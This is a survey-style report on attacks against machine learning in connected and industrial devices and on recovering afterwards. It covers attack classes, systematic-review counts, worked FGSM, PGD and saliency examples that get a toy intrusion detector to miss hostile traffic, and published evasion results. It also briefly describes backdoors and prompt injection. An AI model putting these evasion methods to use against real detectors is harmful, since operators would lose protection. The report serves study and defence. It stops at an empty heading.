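# Attacks on machine learning in connected devices, and how systems are recovered afterwards

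## Where machine learning sits in a connected system, and what can be attacked

A connected system, usually called the Internet of Things (IoT), consists of networked devices that sense or act on the physical world, together with the gateways and cloud services behind them. Examples include household cameras, electricity meters, cars, voice assistants and factory controllers. Many of these devices now depend on machine learning, in which a model somewhere in the system turns measurements into a judgement. The model's behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules that an engineer wrote. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples well enough, and the finished model then runs on new data.

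Machine learning software is open to attacks that ordinary programs do not face. An attacker can mislead a model with an altered input, corrupt its training data, or copy or overwrite its weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies such attacks as adversarial machine learning and leaves break-ins on the surrounding computers to conventional cybersecurity. The two are harder to separate in a connected system, because someone who breaks into a camera or gateway by conventional means may well reach the model file on it.

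Some of these models carry out the product's own functions, such as recognising speech or predicting wear, while others help protect the network. For example, an intrusion detection system is software that flags hostile network traffic or device behaviour, often using a model. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* covers security models, including those used to detect intrusions, detect malware and identify devices. A successful attack on a security model does harm indirectly, by letting another attack through.

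### A pump, from sensor to cloud and back

One example is a pump that circulates cooling water through a factory. Sensors on it measure vibration, bearing temperature and flow, and a controller starts it, stops it and sets its speed. A gateway, here a small computer near the pump, collects the readings and runs a compact model that classifies the vibration as normal or as a sign of wear. The gateway also sends the readings to an on-site archive, which forwards them to the manufacturer's cloud service. Every few months, the cloud service trains a new version of the model on data from many pumps, with labels (the correct answers) taken from maintenance records. It then sends the new version to the gateways as an update.

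The pump is invented, but the arrangement follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies. The guidance uses the Purdue model, which divides industrial networks into levels. Sensors and actuators at level 0 supply training data. Some controllers at level 1 run lightweight, pre-trained models that detect anomalies or help to keep equipment in a safe state. Models at level 2 alert operators to early signs of trouble, and models at level 3 predict maintenance needs from the site archive. Large language models typically run at higher levels, on the business networks.

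The harm a wrong output does depends on who or what acts on it. CISA describes a fictional case in which a model must warn of generator failures 30 days ahead, with the risk that staff replace equipment too early. That model only advises, and staff have weeks to question its warnings. If the pump's model could set the speed by itself, an error would affect the water almost at once. CISA urges caution with such active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

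An attacker could interfere at any point on the route. At the sensor, the attacker can change what is measured, for example by adding vibration to the housing, so that a working sensor accurately reports a misleading signal. The attacker can also take over the sensor and send invented values from it. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* lists inserting fake data among the threats to the sensor layer, along with capturing the device, replaying old messages and "sleep deprivation", which drains a battery by keeping the device awake.

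Sensor readings travel to the gateway over a wired or wireless link, where an intruder may alter, delay or replace them. *Better Safe Than Never*, a survey of adversarial machine learning in IoT, connects this exposure to the networks' large scale and weak security protocols.

The gateway holds the model file, the code that prepares readings for the model, and the threshold at which an output becomes an alarm. Someone with administrator access can copy or rewrite any of these. In the archive and the cloud, an attacker can target the stored readings, the labels, the training code, and the new weights before release. An altered update affects every pump that installs it.

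A manufacturer that does not want to pool raw data can use federated learning, in which each gateway computes a training update from its own readings and a cloud server combines the updates into one shared model. An attacker who controls a single gateway can send a malicious update without breaking into the server.

The route forms a loop when data from the devices is used to retrain the model. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*, a chapter of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's AI security guide, covers models that keep training on data from the running system. A forged reading may therefore mislead the pump's current model and, once it is in the archive, help to poison the next one.

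### Six classes of attack

The names below recur throughout the literature, though not always with the same boundaries.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use of the finished model | Alters an input so that the model gives the wrong output | Influence over the input, plus some knowledge of the model or a chance to query it |
| Poisoning | Training | Corrupts training data or training updates so that the resulting model is wrong | Influence over part of the data, the labels or the updates |
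| Backdoor | Planting before use, triggering during use | Plants behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input | Influence over training data, training code or weights, and later over the input |
| Model extraction | Mostly during use | Copies the model | Read access to the file, or repeated queries |
| Model tampering | After deployment | Changes the stored weights or code | Write access to the device or to its update channel |
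| False data injection | Use of the running system | Sends forged sensor readings | Control of a sensor, its link, or an account that can submit readings |

Evasion has the most exact definition. The model is a function f with weights θ, and x is a true input. The attacker looks for a small change δ that makes f<sub>θ</sub>(x + δ) equal a chosen output t or, in the looser version, any wrong output. One standard formulation is to minimise ‖δ‖, the size of the change, subject to f<sub>θ</sub>(x + δ) = t. Size can mean the number of values altered (the L0 norm), the straight-line distance between the two inputs (L2) or the largest change to any one value (L∞). With photographs, δ is usually kept small so that a person does not notice it. Nobody looks at raw vibration data in that way, and the tighter constraint on the pump's attacker is that the altered values must still be possible for a pump.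 NIST makes a corresponding point about network traffic, where an altered sample must obey the rules of the application or the attack is infeasible.

Devices that pass their input to a large language model, as some voice assistants do, are open to a related attack called prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in the input that override the developer's. This works because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

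False data injection and evasion overlap when an attacker forges a reading with a particular model's decision boundary in mind. Each can also occur without the other. A forged temperature can mislead a human operator or make a fixed-threshold alarm respond wrongly in a system that has no model, and an evasion attack can rely on a physical change to the scene without forging any readings.

Poisoning attacks differ in how much of the model's output they damage. An availability attack degrades the model on nearly all inputs, which makes the model useless but also makes the attack easier to notice in ordinary accuracy figures. A targeted attack spoils the output for a few chosen cases. Attacks also differ in whether the attacker can change labels. An attacker with access to the pump's maintenance records could mark worn bearings as healthy. If the attacker can reach only the sensors, the attack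 has to rely on readings that other people will label correctly, which researchers call clean-label poisoning.

An attacker using a backdoor needs access twice, first to plant the behaviour and then to present the trigger once the model is in use. A backdoored pump model might rate wear correctly in every acceptance test and wrongly report "normal" only when a particular short pattern appears in the signal. The tests would miss the backdoor because the usual test data will not contain that pattern.

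Extraction leaves the original model unchanged. Reading the model file gives the attacker the actual weights, while repeated queries generally give a substitute that performs similarly on the same task. According to NIST, extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since a copy lets the attacker prepare an evasion attack in private and later use it on the original.

Sources use different terms for tampering. OWASP calls it runtime model poisoning, and NIST uses "model poisoning" for both direct changes to a trained model and malicious updates in federated learning. In this report, "poisoning" means corrupting a model through training, and "tampering" means changing a model that is already deployed. The distinction matters for recovery because the manufacturer should still have a sound copy after tampering, whereas poisoning corrupts the official copy.

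### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker knows only its outputs. A white-box attacker can directly calculate how each change in the input affects the output. A black-box attacker has to query the model and learn from its answers, or build a substitute model, develop an attack on that, and hope it also works on the original.

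An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their ability to act on it. An engineer at a rival firm might know every weight in the pump's model but have no way to reach its sensors. NIST therefore lists an attacker's capabilities, such as control of the training data, the model, its inputs in use or the source code, separately from what the attacker knows.

Authors also use these labels differently. NIST counts an attack that uses the model's confidence scores as black-box, but *Roadmap of Adversarial Machine Learning in Internet of Things-Enabled Security Systems* (Harbi, Medani and colleagues, 2024) gives the confidence score as an example of grey-box knowledge. *Better Safe Than Never* classes an attacker who has the model file but not the training data as white-box, while NIST classes the same attacker as grey-box. Two success rates reported under the same label may therefore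 come from attackers with different knowledge or access.

*A Holistic Review* describes white-box knowledge as infeasible in most real attacks and treats it as a way of testing the worst case. That seems right for a model behind a cloud service, but less so for one in a product on sale, because a buyer can open the device. If every unit carries the same model file, opening one exposes the model used in all of them.

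### The model, the device and the physical process

Recovery means restoring correct behaviour after a successful attack, and in a connected system there is more than one thing to restore. Suppose an attacker has overwritten the pump's model so that it outputs "normal" whatever the vibration. Restoring the model means putting back correct weights, along with the code and thresholds around them. If the fault came from training, the training data need checking too.

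Besides replacing the model, the owner has to restore the gateway's software, settings and credentials, because an attacker who still has a password for the gateway can overwrite the new model as easily as the old one.

The physical process may also need repair. While the model's output was "normal", the bearing may have worn through and the water may have overheated, and restoring a clean model file fixes neither problem. Operators can restore the process before they fix the model. CISA asks them to plan how to bypass or replace an AI system and to keep failsafe mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual control. The factory could then run the pump by hand for a week while the model remains broken, if someone there still knows how. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI erodes that skill.

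### Preventing, detecting, recovering

Prevention keeps an attack from succeeding, detection establishes that one is under way or has happened, and recovery gets a device such as a pump working again afterwards. Published response procedures divide the work into finer phases, but these three tasks generally need different tools, although one technique can serve several of them. Adversarial training, for example, trains or retrains a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. It is prevention when done before an attack, and can be part of a repair afterwards. Harbi and colleagues separate proactive defences from reactive ones and observe that most are proactive. Their example of a reactive defence is machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from the start.

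OWASP recommends recording a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, for the approved weights after training. A later comparison will expose tampering on the gateway but not poisoning during training, because the poisoned file is the approved file and its checksum matches. CISA advises checking a model's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or what an operator hears, which could in principle catch either attack. Detecting an attack does not restore sound weights, however. Rollback, the replacement of a model or device image with an earlier version believed to be sound, works only if someone kept such a version and can tell that it predates the attack.

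Whether the model needs repair depends on the attack. Evasion leaves the weights θ unchanged. The model gives a wrong output for the altered input x + δ but still gives the right output for x, and it works as before once the altered input is gone. The owner may want to retrain it anyway, because the same attack would otherwise succeed again. The process may also need restoring, and the altered input should be kept out of the training archive. Poisoning changes the weights to θ′, so the model keeps making errors on clean inputs after the attacker has left. A backdoored model also carries the fault in its weights, even when nobody presents the trigger. NIST lists pruning (cutting out parts of the network), retraining and fine-tuning as ways to clean such a model. After extraction, the model needs no repair, and nothing done to it will retrieve the copy.

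### Four meanings of "most common"

The question of which attack is most common has at least four answers, depending on what one counts.

Paper counts show where researchers put their effort, which depends partly on convenience. Researchers can experiment on altered inputs with only a public dataset and a model, but they need access to a running factory to experiment on one.

"Common" can instead mean that an attack usually works in tests. That success rate depends heavily on how much access the experimenters gave themselves. A white-box attack that nearly always succeeds in tests may be one that hardly any real attacker could carry out.

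Incident records include only the attacks that somebody noticed, understood and wrote down. Evasion attacks don't change the model's weights, so they may leave little evidence if nobody keeps the inputs, and a factory could easily log the result as a faulty sensor. NIST distinguishes research demonstrations from attacks in the wild, and notes that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs control over training.

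Surveys of organisations measure the attacks that respondents report, so their figures depend on who answered and how the question was worded. A respondent may well count a stolen password for an AI product as an attack on AI.

These rankings can differ. For example, researchers could publish hundreds of papers on evading vibration models while the pump's owner reports only a break-in at the gateway in the past year.

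## Which attacks researchers study most

Researchers who attack machine learning in connected systems mostly study evasion. Their most common tools are gradient-based methods, which use a model's internal calculations to find the input changes that most increase its error. These methods ranked first in two systematic reviews, from 2024 and 2026. A systematic review includes its search terms and its rules for accepting papers, so readers can check what was counted. Both counts are small and depend heavily on those rules.

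### Security systems, 2020 to 2024

Harbi and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "adversarial machine learning" or "AML", together with "Internet of Things" or "IoT", and "attacks" or "defense". They selected 65 papers published between 2020 and 2024, then excluded surveys, papers without peer review and papers on IoT applications other than security, which left 16. Fourteen of these are about detecting intrusions or malware, so the review has little bearing on cameras, vehicles or voice assistants.

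The most common attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which appears in 10 of the 16 studies in the review's comparison table. It shifts the input values slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which alters only the most influential values, appears in four. At least three studies corrupted training data instead. One team copied an intrusion detector, but only to prepare an evasion attack on the original.

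Nine of the ten studies that used FGSM also list a defence, usually adversarial training. Adversarial training needs many attacked inputs, and FGSM can make each one in a single step. FGSM is therefore the most studied attack partly because it is useful to defenders.

*A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks*, a broader survey without a systematic search, lists 20 studies in a table. FGSM is again the most common attack, with six studies. This is weak confirmation, because at least three of the 20 also appear to be among Harbi's 16.

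### Industrial systems, 2019 to 2026

Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026) give the larger count in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*. They searched five publishers (ACM, IEEE, Elsevier, MDPI and Springer) for papers from 2019 to 2026. Each paper had to match one of "adversarial machine learning", "adversarial attack" or "adversarial defense", a term for industrial IoT or industrial control systems, and either "machine learning" or "ML". The search returned 5,198 publications, and screening by title and abstract cut these to 157. They accepted only peer-reviewed experimental work in English and preferred journals to conferences. A further search on industrial control systems added two studies, bringing the total to 50.

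Of these, 28 cover attacks and 35 cover defences, so at least 13 cover both. The paper groups the attacks mainly by how the attacker generates them. The table below counts the entries in the paper's seven attack tables and shows what access the attacker had in each study.

| Attack type | Entries | White-box only | Grey-box only | Black-box only | More than one | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
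| Gradient-based | 9 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Saliency-based | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Poisoning | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False data injection | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 14 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

A GAN is a pair of neural networks trained against each other until one produces data that the other cannot distinguish from real data. In reinforcement learning attacks, a program learns by trial and error which manipulations work. Hybrid attacks combine two or more of the other methods.

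The entries add up to 29, although the review has 28 attack studies, probably because one study was counted twice. A study of a neural network that classifies sound spectrograms seems to appear under both gradient-based and saliency-based attacks, with the same list of methods and results.

Gradient-based attacks are the most studied under this scheme, but the rest of the order depends on how the categories were defined. Saliency-based attacks also rely on the model's derivatives, and combining the two groups would give about 12 studies. Only one study is listed under false data injection, but one of the reinforcement learning studies trained a program to forge sensor readings, which also fits that description. The scheme has no category for model extraction or model tampering.

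GANs' second-place ranking is doubtful because four of the five entries also appear in the review's table of detection defences, with much the same results. One of them generates extra samples of rare traffic types so that an intrusion detector can learn from a more balanced dataset. Only the fifth, which disguises malicious traffic to get it past a detector, is clearly an attack.

The counts also don't reliably show how often researchers study each attack, because Alsaidlani and colleagues kept one representative work where several studies covered the same topic, to avoid repetition. If twenty teams had tried FGSM on similar detectors, the table might include only one of their studies. The real lead of gradient-based attacks could therefore be larger than nine to five, but there is no way to tell from these data.

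### How much access the attackers had

According to Alsaidlani and colleagues, 50% of the 28 attack studies assume only white-box access, 21% only black-box access and 18% only grey-box access. Three more studies use more than one setting. The tables list 14 white-box studies, which matches the published figure. They also list six black-box entries, but two of these are probably the same spectrogram study. Counting it once leaves five studies, or 18%, the same as for grey-box access. The published percentages also leave out the GAN study whose access the reviewers could not determine. This omission is hard to notice because the double entry brings the total back to 28.

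The paper also contradicts itself about gradient-based attacks. It reports that six of the nine studies are white-box, but later in the same section it calls these attacks "uniformly white-box" because they rely on access to gradients. Its table agrees with six of nine. Of the three exceptions, one tested a simulated chemical process and a set of semiconductor wafer maps under black-box or grey-box conditions, another manipulated a physical motor system, and the third is the spectrogram study. An attacker does need some model's gradients, but they can come from a substitute model rather than the target.

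Even at 50%, the white-box share makes it harder to judge the danger to a working factory from these studies. Alsaidlani and colleagues treat white-box results as an upper limit on vulnerability. They consider it more realistic that someone attacking an industrial intrusion detector would see network traffic and the detector's outputs but not its gradients. Someone attacking a power grid would need to know how the sensors relate to one another and which readings are physically possible. They accept that an attacker could learn more through an insider, a leaked model or physical access to a device, and physical access is easy to get with a consumer product.

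Harbi and colleagues list a similar mix. Of the 16 studies, seven are white-box only, three are black-box only and one is grey-box only. Two allow either of two settings, and three have no stated setting.

*FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, draws on a dataset of published attacks from several fields. White-box attacks make up about 55% of those in computer vision and speech, while black-box attacks make up about 55% of those in language processing and cybersecurity. Part of the gap between this black-box share and the 21% for industrial IoT may come from labelling, since researchers disagree about where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins.

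### What the search rules leave out

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched for a wider range of work on industrial control systems and got different results. Their paper, *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, covers 101 studies from 2017 to 2026, on both AI that detects attacks and attacks on AI. They sort the attacks on AI into poisoning, evasion and extraction, which were also among their search terms. They accepted only open-access papers in English, which excluded even influential studies if they were available only by subscription. They acknowledge that other search conditions could change both their categories and their totals.

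False data injection has one entry in the 2026 industrial IoT review, but Kim and colleagues found that a substantial part of the research using physical sensor data deals with it. Most of that work uses machine learning to detect forged readings. Researchers have no particular reason to use the word "adversarial" for it, because forged readings can do harm even in a system that has no machine learning model. A search that requires the word will probably miss many of these papers.

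Counting only new attacks can change a review's total just as much. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews attacks on models that use data in rows and columns, as many network detectors do. It includes 22 studies that introduce a new attack technique, and excludes those that mainly propose a defence or test a model with established attacks. Most of the ten FGSM studies in the 2024 review would probably be excluded, because they used a known method to test a defence.

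The balance between studies of attacks and defences also depends on a review's scope. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) covers models that run on the device itself. Its search found 260 studies, of which 90 passed the first screening and 61 passed the last. Of those 61, only 17 concern attacks, while 44 concern defences.

### Ready-made code and data

Alsaidlani and colleagues say gradient-based attacks are popular because they are simple and reproducible. Much of that convenience comes from attack libraries, collections of published code that a team can download to test a new detector without writing the attack itself. In two of the studies in the 2026 review, the experimenters used the CleverHans library to produce their saliency-based attacks.

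*Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines 65 of these libraries. It covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction and three attacks on the privacy of training data. For each library, the paper records who wrote it, whether its main program ran after debugging, the dataset used and the result.

Liu and colleagues list 13 libraries for membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a given record was in the training data. Twelve ran, and the other had missing files and was written for an obsolete version of Python. Eight of the 13 used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the other five used a related photograph set, handwritten digits, location data or synthetic data. Liu and colleagues recommend most of the 65 libraries for real IoT applications, but a library that runs on photographs still needs adapting before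 it can attack a model trained on a pump's vibration data.

The choice of library can also affect how strong an attack appears. The same membership inference attack on CIFAR-10 reached 71% accuracy with one of the libraries and 56% with another.

The availability of code cannot fully explain which attacks researchers study. A dozen working libraries implement membership inference, yet none of the 16 studies in the 2024 review uses it, and it is missing from the attack tables of the 2026 review. Both reviews concentrate on systems that detect or control something, where a wrong output matters more than a privacy leak. Their search terms may also have excluded privacy research.

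Public datasets also influence which attacks researchers study, because few teams can record their own data in a working plant. Alsaidlani and colleagues write that three datasets dominate the industrial literature: SWaT, recorded on a water-treatment testbed, and the network-traffic sets NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. Their dataset table only partly supports this. It lists five studies that use NSL-KDD and four that use SWaT, but only two that use UNSW-NB15, one fewer than for X-IIoTID, a newer set made for industrial IoT. Their criticism of the two network-traffic sets is better founded. Both were designed for general intrusion detection and lack the timing of control loops and the links between sensors and actuators.

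Some experiments use data even further removed from the systems they are meant to represent. In the table of 20 studies in *A Holistic Review*, two classed as attacks on IoT intrusion detection used the image collection CIFAR-10, and one of them also used images of traffic signs. Kim and colleagues found the image collections MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet among the 40 public datasets in the industrial literature they reviewed. Such experiments can show that a method works in principle, but not that it could produce valid network traffic.

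### Papers and real attacks

Publication incentives probably strengthen these habits, although none of the reviews measured this. A new defence is easier to compare with earlier ones if researchers test it with the same attacks and data. This favours FGSM even when a team believes a real intruder would do something else. A large fall in accuracy also makes a clearer paper than a failed attack on a real controller, so failures may go unpublished.

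Real attackers choose their methods for different reasons than researchers do. Someone who already has a gateway's password can switch off an alarm without using a gradient-based attack. The reviews include mostly experimental work, and they count attacks whether or not criminals have ever used them.

Alsaidlani and colleagues found that only a few of the 50 studies they reviewed tested anything in a real industrial environment. An earlier paper they cite describes the same mismatch between academic research and what industry needs. Only one of the 50 studies reported a physical timing measurement. In that experiment, the attackers varied a motor's speed between 100 and 280 revolutions per minute, with an update time of about 0.093 seconds.

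## Experiments with altered inputs

Researchers study evasion more than any other attack. In their experiments, they alter the inputs to a trained model and record how often its output becomes wrong. The reported damage ranges from a loss of six percentage points in accuracy to almost complete failure. Much of this difference comes from how much the attacker knows about the model and which parts of the input the attacker can change.

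### The fast gradient sign method

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss L, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct label. An evasion attacker instead adjusts the input x so that the loss rises. To find the right adjustment, the attacker calculates the gradient ∇L with respect to the input. Its entries, g<sub>1</sub> to g<sub>n</sub>, show how quickly the loss rises as each of the n input values increases. For a small change δ, the new loss is approximately

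L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g<sub>1</sub>δ<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub>δ<sub>2</sub> + … + g<sub>n</sub>δ<sub>n</sub>

Suppose the attacker may move each input value by at most ε. Each term in the sum depends on only one value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Where g<sub>i</sub> is positive, the best choice for δ<sub>i</sub> is ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Doing this for every value at once gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

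x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

The loss then rises by about ε(|g<sub>1</sub>| + |g<sub>2</sub>| + … + |g<sub>n</sub>|). This sum has a term for every input value, so many tiny changes can have a large combined effect. The approximation is reliable only close to x, because the gradient may be quite different after a large step.

### A detector with three features

Suppose an intrusion detector scores each network connection on three features, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. Its weights are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, and its bias, a constant added to every score, is −0.6:

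s = 0.8x<sub>1</sub> − 0.5x<sub>2</sub> + 0.3x<sub>3</sub> − 0.6

The detector raises an alarm when a connection scores above zero. A hostile connection with features (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) scores 0.72 − 0.10 + 0.15 − 0.60 = 0.17, so the detector catches it.

For a hostile connection, the loss rises as the score falls. FGSM therefore lowers x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>3</sub>, which have positive weights, and raises x<sub>2</sub>, which has a negative weight. A change of ε in every feature lowers the score by (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3)ε, or 1.6ε. The alarm stops once ε exceeds 0.17 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.106. With ε = 0.11, the features become (0.79, 0.31, 0.39), the score is −0.006, and the connection goes undetected.

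A detector with more features can be easier to fool in this way. If it had 100 features and their weights averaged 0.5 in size, changing each feature by about 0.0034 would cancel the same score.

Now suppose that x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> describe the hostile commands themselves, and that the attacker can change only x<sub>3</sub>, the amount of padding in the packets. Removing all the padding takes x<sub>3</sub> from 0.5 to its minimum of zero, which lowers the score to 0.02, still high enough to trigger the alarm. To avoid the alarm, the attacker would need to lower x<sub>3</sub> below about −0.07, but real packets can't have negative padding. An experimenter who edits a table of features without checking for impossible values would wrongly count this attack as a success.

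### Other ways to find the change

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single step with many small ones of size α:

x<sub>k+1</sub> = Π(x<sub>k</sub> + α·sign(∇L(x<sub>k</sub>)))

After each step, the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. The attacker then recalculates the gradient at the new point, which helps when the model isn't linear. Alsaidlani and colleagues note that PGD is usually stronger than FGSM but takes more computation. The basic iterative method (BIM) is closely related and also takes repeated small steps. On the three-feature detector, the extra steps don't help because the signs of the gradient never change. The projection can also enforce physical limits. If it holds x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> fixed and keeps x<sub>3</sub> at zero or above, PGD stops at a score of 0.02 and correctly returns a failure.

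A saliency attack on the same detector would change only x<sub>1</sub>, the most influential feature. Lowering it by 0.22 also brings the score to −0.006. This suits an attacker who can reach only the sensor that supplies x<sub>1</sub>.

Attackers who can't calculate the gradient can estimate it from queries. If the detector returns its score, an attacker could raise x<sub>1</sub> by 0.01, see the score go from 0.17 to 0.178, and infer that the weight is 0.8. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) works this way. It needs only a few queries for three features but may need a great many for a large model.

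Some detectors return only "alarm" or "no alarm". The attacker can then mix the hostile input with a harmless one and look for the point at which the alarm starts. For example, a harmless connection with features (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) scores −0.39. An equal mix of this connection and the hostile input scores −0.11 and raises no alarm. A mix that is three-quarters hostile scores 0.03 and raises one, so the boundary must lie between these two mixes. HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, finds such a boundary point and uses more queries to find how to move closer to the hostile input without crossing back to the alarm side. On a live system, the queries may attract attention.

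An attacker can train a GAN to produce hostile traffic in bulk instead of altering one connection at a time, and can use a substitute detector to train the generator. *On and off the manifold* introduces a related method based on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds it. The method changes the code instead of the raw traffic, so that the rebuilt traffic resembles normal network behaviour.

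### What networks and machines allow

Many real systems have limits like the one on x<sub>3</sub>. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) separates the properties of network traffic that an attack depends on from those that it can vary. An attacker can change the flow rate and the number of acknowledgement packets without stopping the attack, but has to keep the protocol type and connection duration the same.

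Sensor readings have physical limits too. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker falsifies the flow readings of a sulphuric acid tank to hide an overflow. The attacker needs to know the highest level that the tank's gauge can report, because a higher reading would be obviously fake. Readings also have to agree with one another, since a level can't rise steadily in a tank that nothing flows into.

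Attacks on photographs are rarely constrained by rules about valid inputs, because almost any combination of pixel values is a valid image. *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image*, a 2019 paper on industrial data, argues that intrusion detection needs different assumptions about the attacker than computer vision does.

Assumptions about what the attacker knows need the same scrutiny. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) object that much of the literature assumes attackers have complete knowledge of the detector or can interact with it freely. Wang and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their survey of attack methods because they consider such attacks less feasible in working systems.

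### Results with full or partial access

The results below come from the 2026 review by Alsaidlani and colleagues. The experiments used different models, data and limits on how much an input could be altered, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| Target | Attack | Access | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial anomaly detector | FGSM or BIM | White-box | 98.7% | 0.03% |
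| The same detector | Selective and iterative gradient sign method | White-box | 98.7% | 14% |
| Microgrid energy-management model | FGSM, BIM and a third gradient-based attack | White-box | 95–99% | 30–40% |
| Classifier of conveyor-belt images | PGD, 20 steps, ε = 0.01 | White-box | 97% | 0% |
| Model of power-grid stability | Physics-constrained attack | White-box | 98% | 38% |
| Random forest intrusion detector | Saliency attack | Grey-box | Not given | 6 points lower |
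| Decision-tree intrusion detector | Saliency attack | Grey-box | Not given | 11 points lower |

The fall from 98.7% to 0.03% comes from a 2021 paper by Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, *Crafting Adversarial Samples for Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. A coin toss would identify anomalies correctly about half the time, so 0.03% means the attack reversed almost every answer.

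The same paper tested the selective and iterative gradient sign method, which cut accuracy to 14%, too low for the detector to be of any use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Adversarial Attack and Defense in Industrial Control Systems* (M.-S. Kim, 2024) explains that the method's inventors wanted an alternative because most earlier attacks produced samples that fooled the detector but would never have reached an industrial device. The 14% is therefore the more useful figure for a plant operator.

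Two other studies in the review suggest that physical constraints alone don't protect a model from an attacker who has full access to it. VAASI, a 2023 method from the same research group, generates physically consistent industrial signals and succeeded in up to 85.5% of attempts. In the power-grid experiment by Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2023), the altered measurements also had to obey the physics of the grid, and accuracy still fell by 60 points.

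Taking away access to the model made a larger difference in the power-grid study. The team developed the altered inputs against a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), then tested them on three other types of model. Those models were right 65%, 75% and 85% of the time, compared with 38% for the random forest. Alsaidlani and colleagues don't give the three models' accuracy before the attack, so it's unclear how much each one lost. They identify this as the only study in their review that directly compares white-box and black-box attacks.

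The saliency results look mild by comparison. They come from an experiment on intrusion detection in power systems, in which the attacker knew which features mattered but had no access to the target models' gradients.

Saliency attacks can also help defenders. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) generated altered samples for SWaT, the water-treatment testbed, and trained a detector on them. The detector then recognised real attacks absent from its training data with 95% accuracy. The 2026 review lists this figure among the results of saliency attacks, where a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of damage.

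### Hostile traffic on an industrial testbed

In *Generating Adversarial Examples Against Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detector in Industrial Control Systems*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) required their altered packets to keep working as attacks. Their testbed was a water tank run by real controller hardware, with part of the process simulated. According to Alsaidlani and colleagues, each packet had to follow the industrial protocol, keep its features within legal ranges and preserve its malicious payload. The team confirmed the attacks' effects on the testbed, including surges in the water level and a controller shutdown.

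In this black-box attack, the team trained a simple neural network as a substitute for the detector and used it to develop the packets. The actual detector fed the outputs of four tree-based models into a fifth model. It had an F1 score of 99.39% on unaltered traffic. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks detected).

The team used an optimisation method to search for changes that satisfied all the constraints. Its success depended heavily on the type of hostile traffic:

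| Hostile traffic | Evasion success |
|---|---|
| Injection of false data or commands | 20.958% |
| Misuse of function codes, which tell a controller what operation to perform | 81.201% |
| Reconnaissance, or scanning the network for information | 100% |

A GAN also reached 100% on reconnaissance traffic and produced packets faster.

One likely reason for the gap is that attackers can alter some packets more freely than others. A scan can vary in many ways and still return information, but an injection packet must deliver a specific value to a specific device, so most of its contents are fixed, like x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> in the three-feature example. In summarizing the paper, M.-S. Kim distinguishes the two methods by how flexible the samples are, which supports this explanation.

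If one successful injection is enough to do harm, an attacker could try several times. At a 21% miss rate, five independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of getting at least one past the detector, but they would also set off about four alarms on average. How much the detector helps then depends on how quickly someone responds.

### Traffic from generators

Yao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Traffic Against Deep-Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System in Industrial IoT*, also worked with whole packets. Many earlier attacks changed only the summary features that a detector calculates from packets, such as average packet size. Altered features may not match any traffic a device could send, but an attacker can at least try to transmit an altered packet.

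Yao and colleagues used a GAN and a substitute detector. Alsaidlani and colleagues report that up to 99% of the traffic evaded detection and that about 30% of it transferred across four types of detector. They call this the most realistic of the GAN studies they reviewed, and they emphasize the 99%, which they treat as achieved without white-box access to the detector. The 30% may be a better guide to a real attack, because a transfer rate usually measures how often an input developed against one model also fools another, and an attacker who has to guess which detector a factory uses depends on such transfer.

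### An attacker that learns from alarms

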